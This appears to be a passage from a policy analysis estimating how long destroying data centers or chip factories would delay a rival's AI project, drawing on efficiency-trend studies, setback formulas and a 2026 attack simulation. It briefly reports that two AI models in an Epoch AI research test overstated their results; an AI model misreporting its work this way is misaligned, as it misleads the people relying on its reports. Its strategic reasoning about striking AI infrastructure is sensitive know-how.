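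Another problem is that researchers often treat all developers as equally skilled at any given date. In an example from Ho and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and trained it to a similar level of performance with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from these two models would suggest that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. But the difference came from OpenAI being more efficient than xAI, at least for those two models, rather than from advances made that month.

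Companies can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much performance-relevant value out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs about 41 times less compute than one at the 10th. If more efficient developers happened to join the sample later, an equation would wrongly attribute the effect of their skill to the passage of time. Parker Whitfill objects, according to Epoch AI's explainer, that this could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

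Post-training can distort estimates in either direction. A study that ignores it, like the 2024 baseline, misses real gains. Epoch AI lists estimates of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques and roughly 10× for the arrival of reasoning models, at least on some science and mathematics tests. These gains are mostly one-time, so they don't convert simply into an annual rate. Anthropic has informally put post-training gains at 3× a year, without explaining the figure.

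A study will exaggerate progress if it counts the higher scores from post-training but not the compute used to achieve them. Scher judged that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though he noted that Grok 4 was an exception. If he is right, the omission hardly matters for most of these models. Reasoning models also do more calculation each time they answer a question. If a new model matches an old one by doing more of this calculation, part of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used to answer questions.

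Compute estimates for distilled models depend on whether they include the training of the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the smaller model's training, although it could not exist without the larger one. Scher includes distilled models because followers do learn from existing ones. That is reasonable for a rival that can use a leading model or download its weights, but a rival without such access could not expect the same savings.

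The Rosetta Stone paper's main approach gives about 5× with distilled models and 6× without them. This small difference is only weakly reassuring, because companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, and some distilled models probably remain in the restricted sample. Excluding distilled models could also affect the lines more than the equations, since the models that reach a given level with the least compute are the most likely to have been distilled.

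Finally, developers may tune their models to the tests. If scores rise faster than real ability, every method here will overstate the gains. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies had publicized with other benchmarks. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the publicized set, a difference that equals less than three months of progress at the recent pace and was not statistically significant. The test can't detect tuning that raises scores on both sets, so it isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to think that tuning explains most of the measured gain.

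### Do the rates add up over several years?

A rate of 10× a year becomes hard to believe when compounded. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should have been about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's explainer points out that their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. The lower baseline has the same problem. The 2024 study's estimates imply a gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed even a 10,000× gain between actual models. Such a gain would be hard to observe, since early researchers did not train old designs on huge amounts of compute.

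*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, is the most skeptical account. It estimates the gains in core learning algorithms since 2018 at probably less than 10×, or about 30% a year. This excludes the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering work that has a natural limit.

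The essay also questions a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A cluster's efficiency can fall when it expands, and Amodei may count engineers' work to restore it as an algorithmic gain, even though the extra chips are already included in total compute. The essay acknowledges that its author has no experience training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal. The distinction between algorithms and data matters less here than in debates about AI research, because better data that cuts the compute a rival needs weakens denial as much as a better algorithm would. However, data engineering may not continue at the same pace forever, and data that comes from a larger model requires access to that model.

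Comparing two models from the same company provides a check that doesn't depend on fitting a trend across companies, so differences in skill between companies can't explain the result. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b in 2025, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's other models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to do as well. Its estimate implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, or between 30-fold and 3,000-fold over about five years. A gain of 10× a year would have produced a 100,000-fold improvement over the same period.

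A cheaper example points to the low end of that range. Nanochat, a small model that anyone can train for about $73, matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI around $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 6 of this drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years comes to just under 2× a year.

Recent pairs of models suggest faster progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and, in its reasoning mode, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of around 40× a year. Progress may have sped up, which Ho considers possible. The short comparison may also have captured a one-time gain, such as the introduction of reasoning, which would make the annual rate unsustainable. The recent pace may still be the relevant one for a setback lasting a year or less, but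 the GPT-3 comparison, which favors a rate of 2× to 5× a year, is a better guide for a deterrent that has to hold for five years or more.

### Training efficiency and falling prices

Reports of AI progress often cite a larger figure, the fall in the price of using a model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), put the decline at six times as fast as the decline in the cost of computing.

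The 13× figure is close to some estimates of training efficiency, but it measures the price of an answer, which depends on the cost of chips, the seller's profit margin, the size of the model and the number of words it generates while reasoning. That price generally falls when a company distills a large model into a small one, even if training the large one takes as much compute as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate meant to isolate the role of algorithms. It covers only open-weight models, where competition among sellers has less effect on the trend, and attributes about 1.3× a year to cheaper hardware and about 3× to algorithms. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of the cheapest models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more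 brittle in other uses.

More efficient inference helps a state that has lost its large clusters but already has a capable model, because its remaining chips can do more work. The state may also save some compute in training, since developers now run models at length to generate practice problems and solutions for the next ones. But a 13-fold annual fall in inference prices doesn't mean the state can train a new leading model with a thirteenth of the chips.

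## Would efficiency gains continue after large clusters were lost?

These rates come from years in which AI developers had more chips every month. A strike would end that growth for the project it hit. With fewer experiments and smaller training runs, the project's algorithmic efficiency might improve more slowly. If the slowdown is large, the setback formula underestimates how long recovery would take.

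### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A scale-dependent gain is an efficiency gain that is larger at larger amounts of training compute. The best evidence for such gains comes from a 2025 MIT paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies. They took a small modern transformer and swapped out its improvements one at a time. Most were worth less than 2×. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers favored before 2017. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few techniques they could not test brought the total to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

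They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the transformer's lead grew with size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (An earlier version of the paper gave slightly lower figures.) By contrast, the improvements researchers have made to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

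Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs accounts for 352× of this. Another 3.7× comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. This correction also saves more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

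The weakness of this estimate is how far it extrapolates. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained. A 25% error in the difference between the two slopes could put the total gain as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it across that range. LSTMs might also do better at large sizes if researchers spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the transformer's lead grows with scale, but weak evidence of how big it is in a modern training run.

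Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The team, from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), reviewed well-known advances and sorted them by whether they help at every scale or mainly at large ones. The biggest gains were in the large-scale group:

| Advance | What it changes | Estimated gain | Where it helps |
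|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once | 20–50× | Mainly large runs |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks for each word | 7–11× | Mainly large runs |
| Sparse attention | Skips most comparisons between words | 4.8–7× | Mainly large runs |
| Rotary embeddings | Keeps track of word order | 1.7× | All runs |
| Layer normalization | Stabilizes training | 1.7× | All runs |

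XLab's experiments only partly support this division. Sparse attention and another technique from the large-scale group made a 50-million-parameter model much less efficient and a 110-million-parameter model slightly less efficient. The loss shrank as the model grew, as expected, but the team never tested a model large enough for either technique to save compute. Three techniques that were supposed to help at any scale, applied together, produced a 3.5× efficiency gain in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one.

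### What a project with smaller runs would lose

In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as *C*^(−0.093) for transformers and *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where *C* is training compute. Setting the two errors equal gives the transformer's advantage *G*:

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

A training run ten times larger therefore gets about 2.4 times the advantage from using transformers instead of LSTMs. A project that lost 90% of its chips would lose a factor of 10 in effective compute, measured against the transformers it already uses, and would have to recover it with new chips or improvements on its current methods. Measured against LSTMs, the loss would be a factor of 24, but the project has no reason to go back to LSTMs.

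The choice of reference also affects the measured growth rates. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models that use identical methods in ever larger runs. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the measured progress in efficiency may likewise depend on larger runs, and a project whose runs have stopped growing would no longer get it.

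Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the earlier version of the MIT results to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in training runs. In those results, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew. With runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7, which roughly halves the rate *s*. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the transformer, and there may not be another change like it.

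Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress without that switch. They trained transformers with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, using combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The MIT team found a similar shortfall when it combined improvements, so a project that tries to make up for lost chips by combining many small improvements should expect less than the product of their individual gains.

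Putting these slower rates into the earlier formula gives the following setbacks, in months, after a loss of 90% of the hardware.

| Basis for the efficiency rate | Gain per year | Hardware keeps growing 2.5× a year | Hardware stops: return to the pre-strike level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low central estimate for growing runs | 3× | 14 | 25 |
| Runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9× | 18 | 44 |
| Runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 20 | 61 |

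If hardware keeps growing, the slower rates add only four to six months. They matter much more if chip production has stopped too, because the project then depends on efficiency alone.

The lower rows probably overstate the problem for a leading project. At 40% of its peak speed, a single H100 could finish a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours. A company that kept 10,000 of 100,000 chips could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the far end of the MIT extrapolation, in about an hour. In three months it could reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²⁶ before the strike. The important question for this company is whether new methods work much worse at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP than at 3 × 10²⁶, and nobody has published experiments on that.

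The MIT results also cast more doubt on the older estimates of efficiency gains than on the newer ones. The 2024 study covers the switch to transformers, which may have inflated its estimate. The newer frontier estimates of 3.5× and 6× a year come from comparing recent transformers with each other, so the switch can't have inflated them.

Other algorithmic gains may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites estimates of 7× for runs of 10²² FLOP from one paper and 20× for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP from another. In both papers, the gain rises with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models, also seems to work badly in small models. Forethought thinks its gains are probably scale-dependent, though no one has measured this cleanly.

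Some efficiency gains shrink as training runs grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of training data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. XLab's drop from 3.5× to 1.8× also suggests that gains can shrink with scale. A project forced into smaller runs would benefit relatively more from such improvements, but would lose part of that benefit as it rebuilt its clusters.

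### How much compute research needs

Small runs can be enough to discover an idea that is most valuable in large ones. The transformer is the clearest example. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. The transformer's advantage was already large at that scale. Even in the MIT team's smallest comparison, which used about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or roughly a second of calculation for an H100 at full speed, the transformer was nearly eight times as efficient as an LSTM.

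The paper catalogs 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original experiments for each one used. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, could have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some took many chips for a short time. The paper concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

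Josephson (2025), one of the XLab study's researchers, draws nearly the opposite lesson in his account of it, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical efficiency gain to advances that depend on large compute, and he expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of more of them. The two positions are partly compatible, because the catalog counts every innovation equally and half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress. But the transformer, which dominates XLab's total, falls well within the catalog's limits. Its history suggests that a shortage of chips hinders the use of a big idea more than its discovery.

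Developers still have to find out which ideas hold up in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a valuable method may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small tests. Tom Davidson, who has written on automating AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few projects can afford the largest ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which ideas will scale. If he is right, 10,000 surviving chips could still run many such experiments at once, but 1,000 could run only a few.

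These requirements are rising. In the catalog, the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5× a year, and the hardware about 2.1×. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take roughly 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 surviving H100s could do that much computation in three days, 1,000 would need a month, and 100 would need most of a year. A large developer could therefore still do research of this kind after losing 90% of its compute, but almost none after losing 99.9%.

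The catalog's figures probably understate what a research program uses. They come from published papers, so they leave out failed experiments, work inside companies that publish little, and later tests of whether a method works at scale. They also omit post-training. Companies' budgets suggest that these omissions are large. Denain and Wu estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute goes to work other than final training runs, and a company wouldn't spend billions of dollars this way if a few machines were enough. But plentiful compute encourages waste, and researchers with fewer chips would choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

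DeepSeek is the closest real case. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Llama model took about 31 million on better chips. Over two months, that is about 1,900 chips instead of 21,000. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important techniques work best at scale, so a few thousand chips are evidently enough to benefit from them. But the 2.8 million chip-hours cover only the final run. DeepSeek also had a steady stock of chips and could read other companies' papers, whereas a company that had just lost its main site would have to rebuild and do research at the same time.

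Given these findings, efficiency gains are much more likely to slow after a strike than to stop. Halving *s*, as in the earlier example, is a reasonable working assumption for a leader that loses 90% of its chips, and it is close to what Forethought's comparison implies. It is still a guess, because no leading developer has ever lost most of its compute.

### What survives a strike

Most of what makes training efficient is knowledge and data, which would survive the loss of a data center. The Chinchilla correction, for example, is a rule for choosing the size of a model. Datasets are files, so a company can keep copies elsewhere. If Patel and Han are right that better data has contributed more than better designs, then much of what produced recent progress is easy to back up.

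The weights of existing models can also survive if the company kept a copy at another site. Besides serving customers, a large model can supply practice problems and material for distillation, and can help run training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one of OpenAI's large models post-trained a smaller one by itself, from fairly vague instructions. All of these uses take chips, but far fewer than training another model of the same size from scratch.

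The project could no longer run large experiments. Its researchers could still come up with ideas and test them at small scale, but they would have trouble finding out which ones still work at the scale they hope to return to. The project would also have less compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems. These losses would grow over time, because the project would keep the methods it had before the strike but miss later discoveries that it would have made with its old cluster.

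### Why catch-up rates mislead for a struck leader

If the project that loses its clusters is ahead of every other developer, the catch-up rate of 10× a year is not a guide to how quickly it will recover. A leader that still has its weights doesn't need to catch up, because it has kept its old capability and lost only the means to advance beyond it.

Unlike a follower, a leader also has no better model to learn from. Distilling its own model helps only indirectly, by producing a smaller one that can serve users and free some chips for training.

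Say the leader wants a capability that needs ten times the effective compute of its largest run so far. It loses 90% of its chips, so it now has to grow a hundredfold. With hardware growing 2.5× a year and efficiency at the rate *s*, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 2.5 + s}$$

At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the strike causes a delay of 17 months. At a frontier rate of 3×, the delay is 27 months, and if the strike also cut the efficiency gain to 1.9×, it would be about 36 months. An attacker who relied on the catch-up rate would therefore underestimate the delay by 10 to 19 months and might wrongly conclude that a strike was pointless.

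The catch-up rate does apply if another developer reaches the capability first. Once that developer releases its model, the struck project can study it, buy access to it, or download it if the weights are public. How long denial lasts against a leader therefore depends partly on releases by its competitors, including companies in the country that carried out the strike.

### Does AI-run research change the answer?

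AI systems now do part of the research that makes AI more efficient. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's summary of the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and is 1.4× when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

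If a recovering project improved at twice the old pace, its setback would be half as long, for example 7 months instead of 14. But METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year comes from studying a company that had all its chips. For a project that had just lost nine tenths of its hardware, the shortage of chips would be an obvious bottleneck.

Automation also makes research depend more on chips, because AI researchers need hardware to run on, while human researchers can keep thinking after a strike. The Decoder reports that the amount of text OpenAI's models generate per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. After a strike, AI researchers would need the same surviving chips as the experiments they design and the models they are meant to improve. But unlike a training run, many separate copies of an AI researcher can work on scattered chips without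 fast connections between sites, so a struck project would probably regain its AI workforce before its capacity for large experiments.

How much that workforce could discover is uncertain. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

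This was a single method, and later models may improve quickly, but other tests show a similar pattern. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. The best models did far better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a report on two case studies, likewise finds that agents have mostly made progress where success is easy to verify.

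METR's results and these tests are compatible if AI speeds up research mainly by doing a lot of incremental work. Such work would still help a project short of chips, because an agent can filter data, tune settings and combine known techniques, and check the results with small experiments. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observes that many past improvements in training data look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error. After a strike, AI may therefore keep finding small improvements that take little compute to test. It seems less likely to produce another advance like the transformer, which accounts for 72% of the progress in the MIT reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale.

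This could change within a year or two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast assumes the chips stay in place, but progress that fast would make the timing of a strike important. An attack in 2024 would have left a project with models that could help with code, whereas one in late 2026 would leave it with models that can run experiments for days, as long as copies of the weights survived. If AI researchers learn to find new methods with little compute, a state that waits for clearer evidence of danger before striking will face a rival that needs fewer people and chips to recover.

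## How long would destroying data centers set a project back?

The setback formula uses fixed growth rates for hardware and efficiency. After a real attack, both rates would depend on how many chips survived, whether factories kept supplying more, and how the damaged country's government responded. A 2026 simulation of attacks on AI compute in the United States and China models these factors together. Overall, it estimates that even extensive attacks would delay a determined country by roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

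### How the simulation measures delay

The simulation uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario: an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. Each corresponds to an amount of effective compute. The delay is how much later a country reaches that amount after an attack than it would have without one. Nobody knows how much effective compute either milestone needs, so the dates are much less reliable than the comparison between attacks.

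The simulation takes its rate of hardware growth from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year. It uses Epoch AI's data on clusters for each country's share and how that share is spread across sites. Those data contain little information about China, so the simulation starts from an outside estimate that China has about 14% of the world's AI compute. It lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly closed the channels through which Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent chips.

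The estimates of efficiency gains come from the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. In that model, algorithmic progress depends on compute, which researchers need for experiments and, increasingly, for running AI systems that do research themselves. An attack therefore leaves a project with fewer chips to train on and also slows its algorithmic progress. Because compute has diminishing returns in research, a project can lose a large share of its chips and slow down by a smaller share, but the damage grows steeply as the loss approaches 100%.

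The simulation compares attacks that differ in four ways: the share of a country's compute they destroy, whether they also cut off chip production, whether they happen once or continue, and whether the government afterwards pools the surviving chips. The share destroyed is an input, so the results don't account for how hard it would be to destroy that much. The researcher who built the simulation expects that a serious attempt would involve several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power.

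### Clusters, chip supply, or both

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing AI compute barely changes when it reaches either milestone. If its stock of chips grows 2.25× a year, the chips it owns today would make up only a fifth of its total in two years. Destroying 90% of them therefore removes 18% of the compute it would have had after two years and 8% after three.

In the simulation, the longest delay from stopping chip production is nearly ten times the longest delay from destroying clusters, because most of the compute a project will use doesn't exist yet. The simulation assumes that an attack on the few factories that make and package advanced chips would eliminate more than 90% of new supply for years. Attacking clusters as well adds little to the longest delay, but the delay then shrinks less when the milestone is close than it would if only production were attacked.

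A small change to the setback formula shows where this pattern comes from. Let the country have one unit of hardware on the day of the attack. It loses a fraction *f* of that hardware and a fraction *g* of all the chips it would have received later. After *t* years it has

$$K(t) = (1-f) + (1-g)\left(e^{ht}-1\right)$$

A capability that was due *T*₀ years after the attack now arrives when

$$K(t)\,e^{st} = e^{(h+s)T_0}$$

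The setback is *t* − *T*₀. The table shows it in months, assuming planned hardware growth of 2.25× a year and efficiency gains of 3× a year.

| When the capability was due | 90% of existing chips lost | 90% of new supply lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the attack | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 1 year after | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 years after | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 years after | Under 1 | 13 | 14 |

The original formula assumes that *f* and *g* are equal, so *K*(*t*) = (1 − *f*)*e*^(*ht*). Its 14-month setback therefore applies to a country that loses nine tenths of both its chips and its future deliveries.

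The gap between the two kinds of attack is wider in the simulation than in the table. One likely reason is that a long chip shortage also slows research in the simulation, whereas in the table efficiency improves at 3× a year whatever happens to the chips.

In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and most chip production, then keeps destroying 90% of the new compute the country installs each month. The country can use only about 1% of its planned supply. This scenario causes the longest delays in the simulation and shows most clearly how much efficiency gains matter. With *f* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.99, a capability due in a year would arrive 68 months late if efficiency never improved, but only 26 months late if it improved 3× a year.

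If the campaign also halved the rate of efficiency gains, the delay would be about 44 months, which is longer than any delay the simulation found for an attack in the last year. The three-year limit therefore probably depends on software progress staying fast in a country that has hardly any working chips.

### Striking early or striking late

An attack on chip production is most effective years before the dangerous capability arrives. In the table, it delays a capability that was three years away by 13 months, but one that was six months away by only 3 months, because by then the project has already installed most of the chips it needs. In the simulation, the benefit of such an attack levels off at about the time developers begin to produce models clearly powerful enough to frighten a rival.

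Attacks on clusters, by contrast, achieve almost nothing early, since new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. They are most useful just before the final training run. A state that waits for good evidence has only this option left, which delays the project by about four months in the table.

A government that prefers to act early would have to start a war based on a forecast of superintelligence, and such forecasts differ by years. An attack can also come too early. If the factories recovered after three years and resumed their original schedule, later deliveries would eventually far exceed the number of chips that were never made, just as they would exceed the number lost in a destroyed cluster. Attacking production could also hurt the attacker. China still relies on imported and smuggled chips from some of the same factories that supply American companies, so destroying those factories would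 slow its own projects.

In the simple formula, the combined attack avoids the problem of timing because it sets a project back 14 months whenever it happens. But it is also the largest and most provocative attack short of a continuing campaign, so a state could hardly present it as a limited measure to gain time for negotiations.

### Pooling the chips that survive

A country's leading AI company owns only part of the country's compute, and it uses some of its share to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over other companies' chips and give them to the leader. The simulation assumes that the government gives the leader 90% of the country's surviving compute and of later deliveries, and that the leader uses all of this for research and training. Before the attack, the leader used 37% of its compute to serve customers.

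In the simulation, pooling in the same month as the attack almost cancels the effect of the combined strike on clusters and production. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the leader owned a quarter of the country's AI compute and used 63% of it for research and training, or about 16% of the national total. Pooling raises that share to 90%, a 5.7-fold increase. If every company has lost 90% of its chips, the leader still has 57% as much compute for research and training as it had before the attack.

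The next table separates the three sources of recovery for this example. It gives the months until the leading project regains its pre-attack level of effective compute after losing 90% of existing chips and, in cases where new chips still arrive, 90% of new supply.

| What grows after the attack | Without pooling | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 34 | 8 |
| Efficiency only, at 3× a year | 25 | 6 |
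| Both | 14 | 4 |

In this example, pooling immediately closes about three quarters of the tenfold gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. Over the next four months, efficiency gains close another 14% of the gap and new chips close 10%. With pooling alone, the project would stay at 57% of its old level.

A weaker attack can help the leading project. If the attacker only cuts new supply by 90% and the government responds by pooling chips, the leader in this example has more chips for research and training than it would have had in peacetime for about three years. The simulation produces the same result. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might frighten Washington into concentrating chips more than any company could have by buying them.

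Several things could make pooling less effective than this. Chips that serve customers are often in smaller buildings, and they come from different manufacturers, so engineers would have to adapt their software before using them together. If the government could redirect only half of the surviving chips to research and training, the 4 months in the table would become 7. Taking compute away from customers also cuts off the income that pays for new data centers, and it deprives the rest of the economy of AI services when the country may be at war. Pooling also works only once, because after a second attack of the same size, the leader would already hold nearly all the chips.

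Pooling chips probably cancels most of the delay only if the attack persuades the government to do it. The simulation measures delay against a future in which the chips stay with their owners. But a government that believes superintelligence is close might pool them without being attacked, for the same reasons that make its rival consider an attack. Pooling would then be part of the original schedule, and the attack would set the project back the full 14 months.

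### Assumptions about software, money and scale

The simulation's most important assumption is that AI will speed up its own development. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a project can make up for lost computing power with better software long before it replaces its hardware. Even if algorithmic efficiency grew at a fixed rate, a rate of 10× a year instead of 3× would cut the setback from the combined attack without pooling from 14 months to 9.

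Surveys of Anthropic's employees provide some evidence of such acceleration. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the benefit. They assume that the speedup in excess of 1× doubles every five months, more slowly than the surveys imply, and they expect the speedup to reach about 20× when AI can take over coding entirely. At that rate, going from 4× to 20× would take about 13 months.

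Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, though. METR estimated Anthropic's overall acceleration at only about twofold, and a chip shortage would reduce it. The simulation includes this effect, but how strongly research depends on compute is a guess for losses this large.

The simulation also assumes that the defender keeps to its original building plans. Its author acknowledges that an attack might frighten off investors and insurers, and that the government would then have to replace their money. In the mildest case, where a project loses 90% of its clusters but chip production continues, a capability that was due in a year is delayed by just under 3 months. If the attack also stops all new installations for a year, after which they resume a year behind schedule, the delay rises to 9 months. For this kind of attack, the loss of financial backing could easily delay the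 project more than the destruction of the clusters.

Last, the simulation applies the same efficiency gains to small training runs as to large ones. If the largest gains depend on training at large scale, a project confined to small clusters would recover more slowly than the simulation predicts, until it had enough chips for a large run again.

### Recovery times after the 2026 strikes

The Amazon data centers that Iranian drones hit in March 2026 provide the best record of physical damage so far. Six months later, Amazon's cloud division said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the United Arab Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. The company said it was replacing the damaged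 infrastructure and would report on progress in the coming months. Recovery will therefore take more than six months, but Amazon has not given a date.

This is consistent with TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which cites security researchers' projection that a successful attack could take a $2 billion data center offline for six months to a year. The projection concerns the failure of critical equipment, and structural damage like that in Bahrain could take longer to repair.

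Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its buildings, but only because Amazon had spare capacity elsewhere. An AI developer that lost its main training cluster would need tens of thousands of unused chips, preferably in one place. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI compute already is. The developer would probably have to take chips from other users, which is why pooling has such a large effect in the simulation.

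The strikes also provide a modest test of whether companies keep investing after an attack. Amazon kept its plan for $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and a few weeks before the September announcement it unveiled a third data center campus in Louisiana, at a cost of $6 billion. But the damaged sites were a small part of its global business, and the new campus is far from Iran. Investors might react differently to an attack on the largest campuses in the United States. The UAE, which is closer to the danger, is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

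The war also disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories need. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, and Iranian drones shut down its main plant on March 2. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes a helium consultant who expected the plant to stay closed for at least two to three months. He thought the supply chain would need four to six months to return to normal, even if the fighting stopped at once. Other press reports suggested repairs to the production lines could take years.

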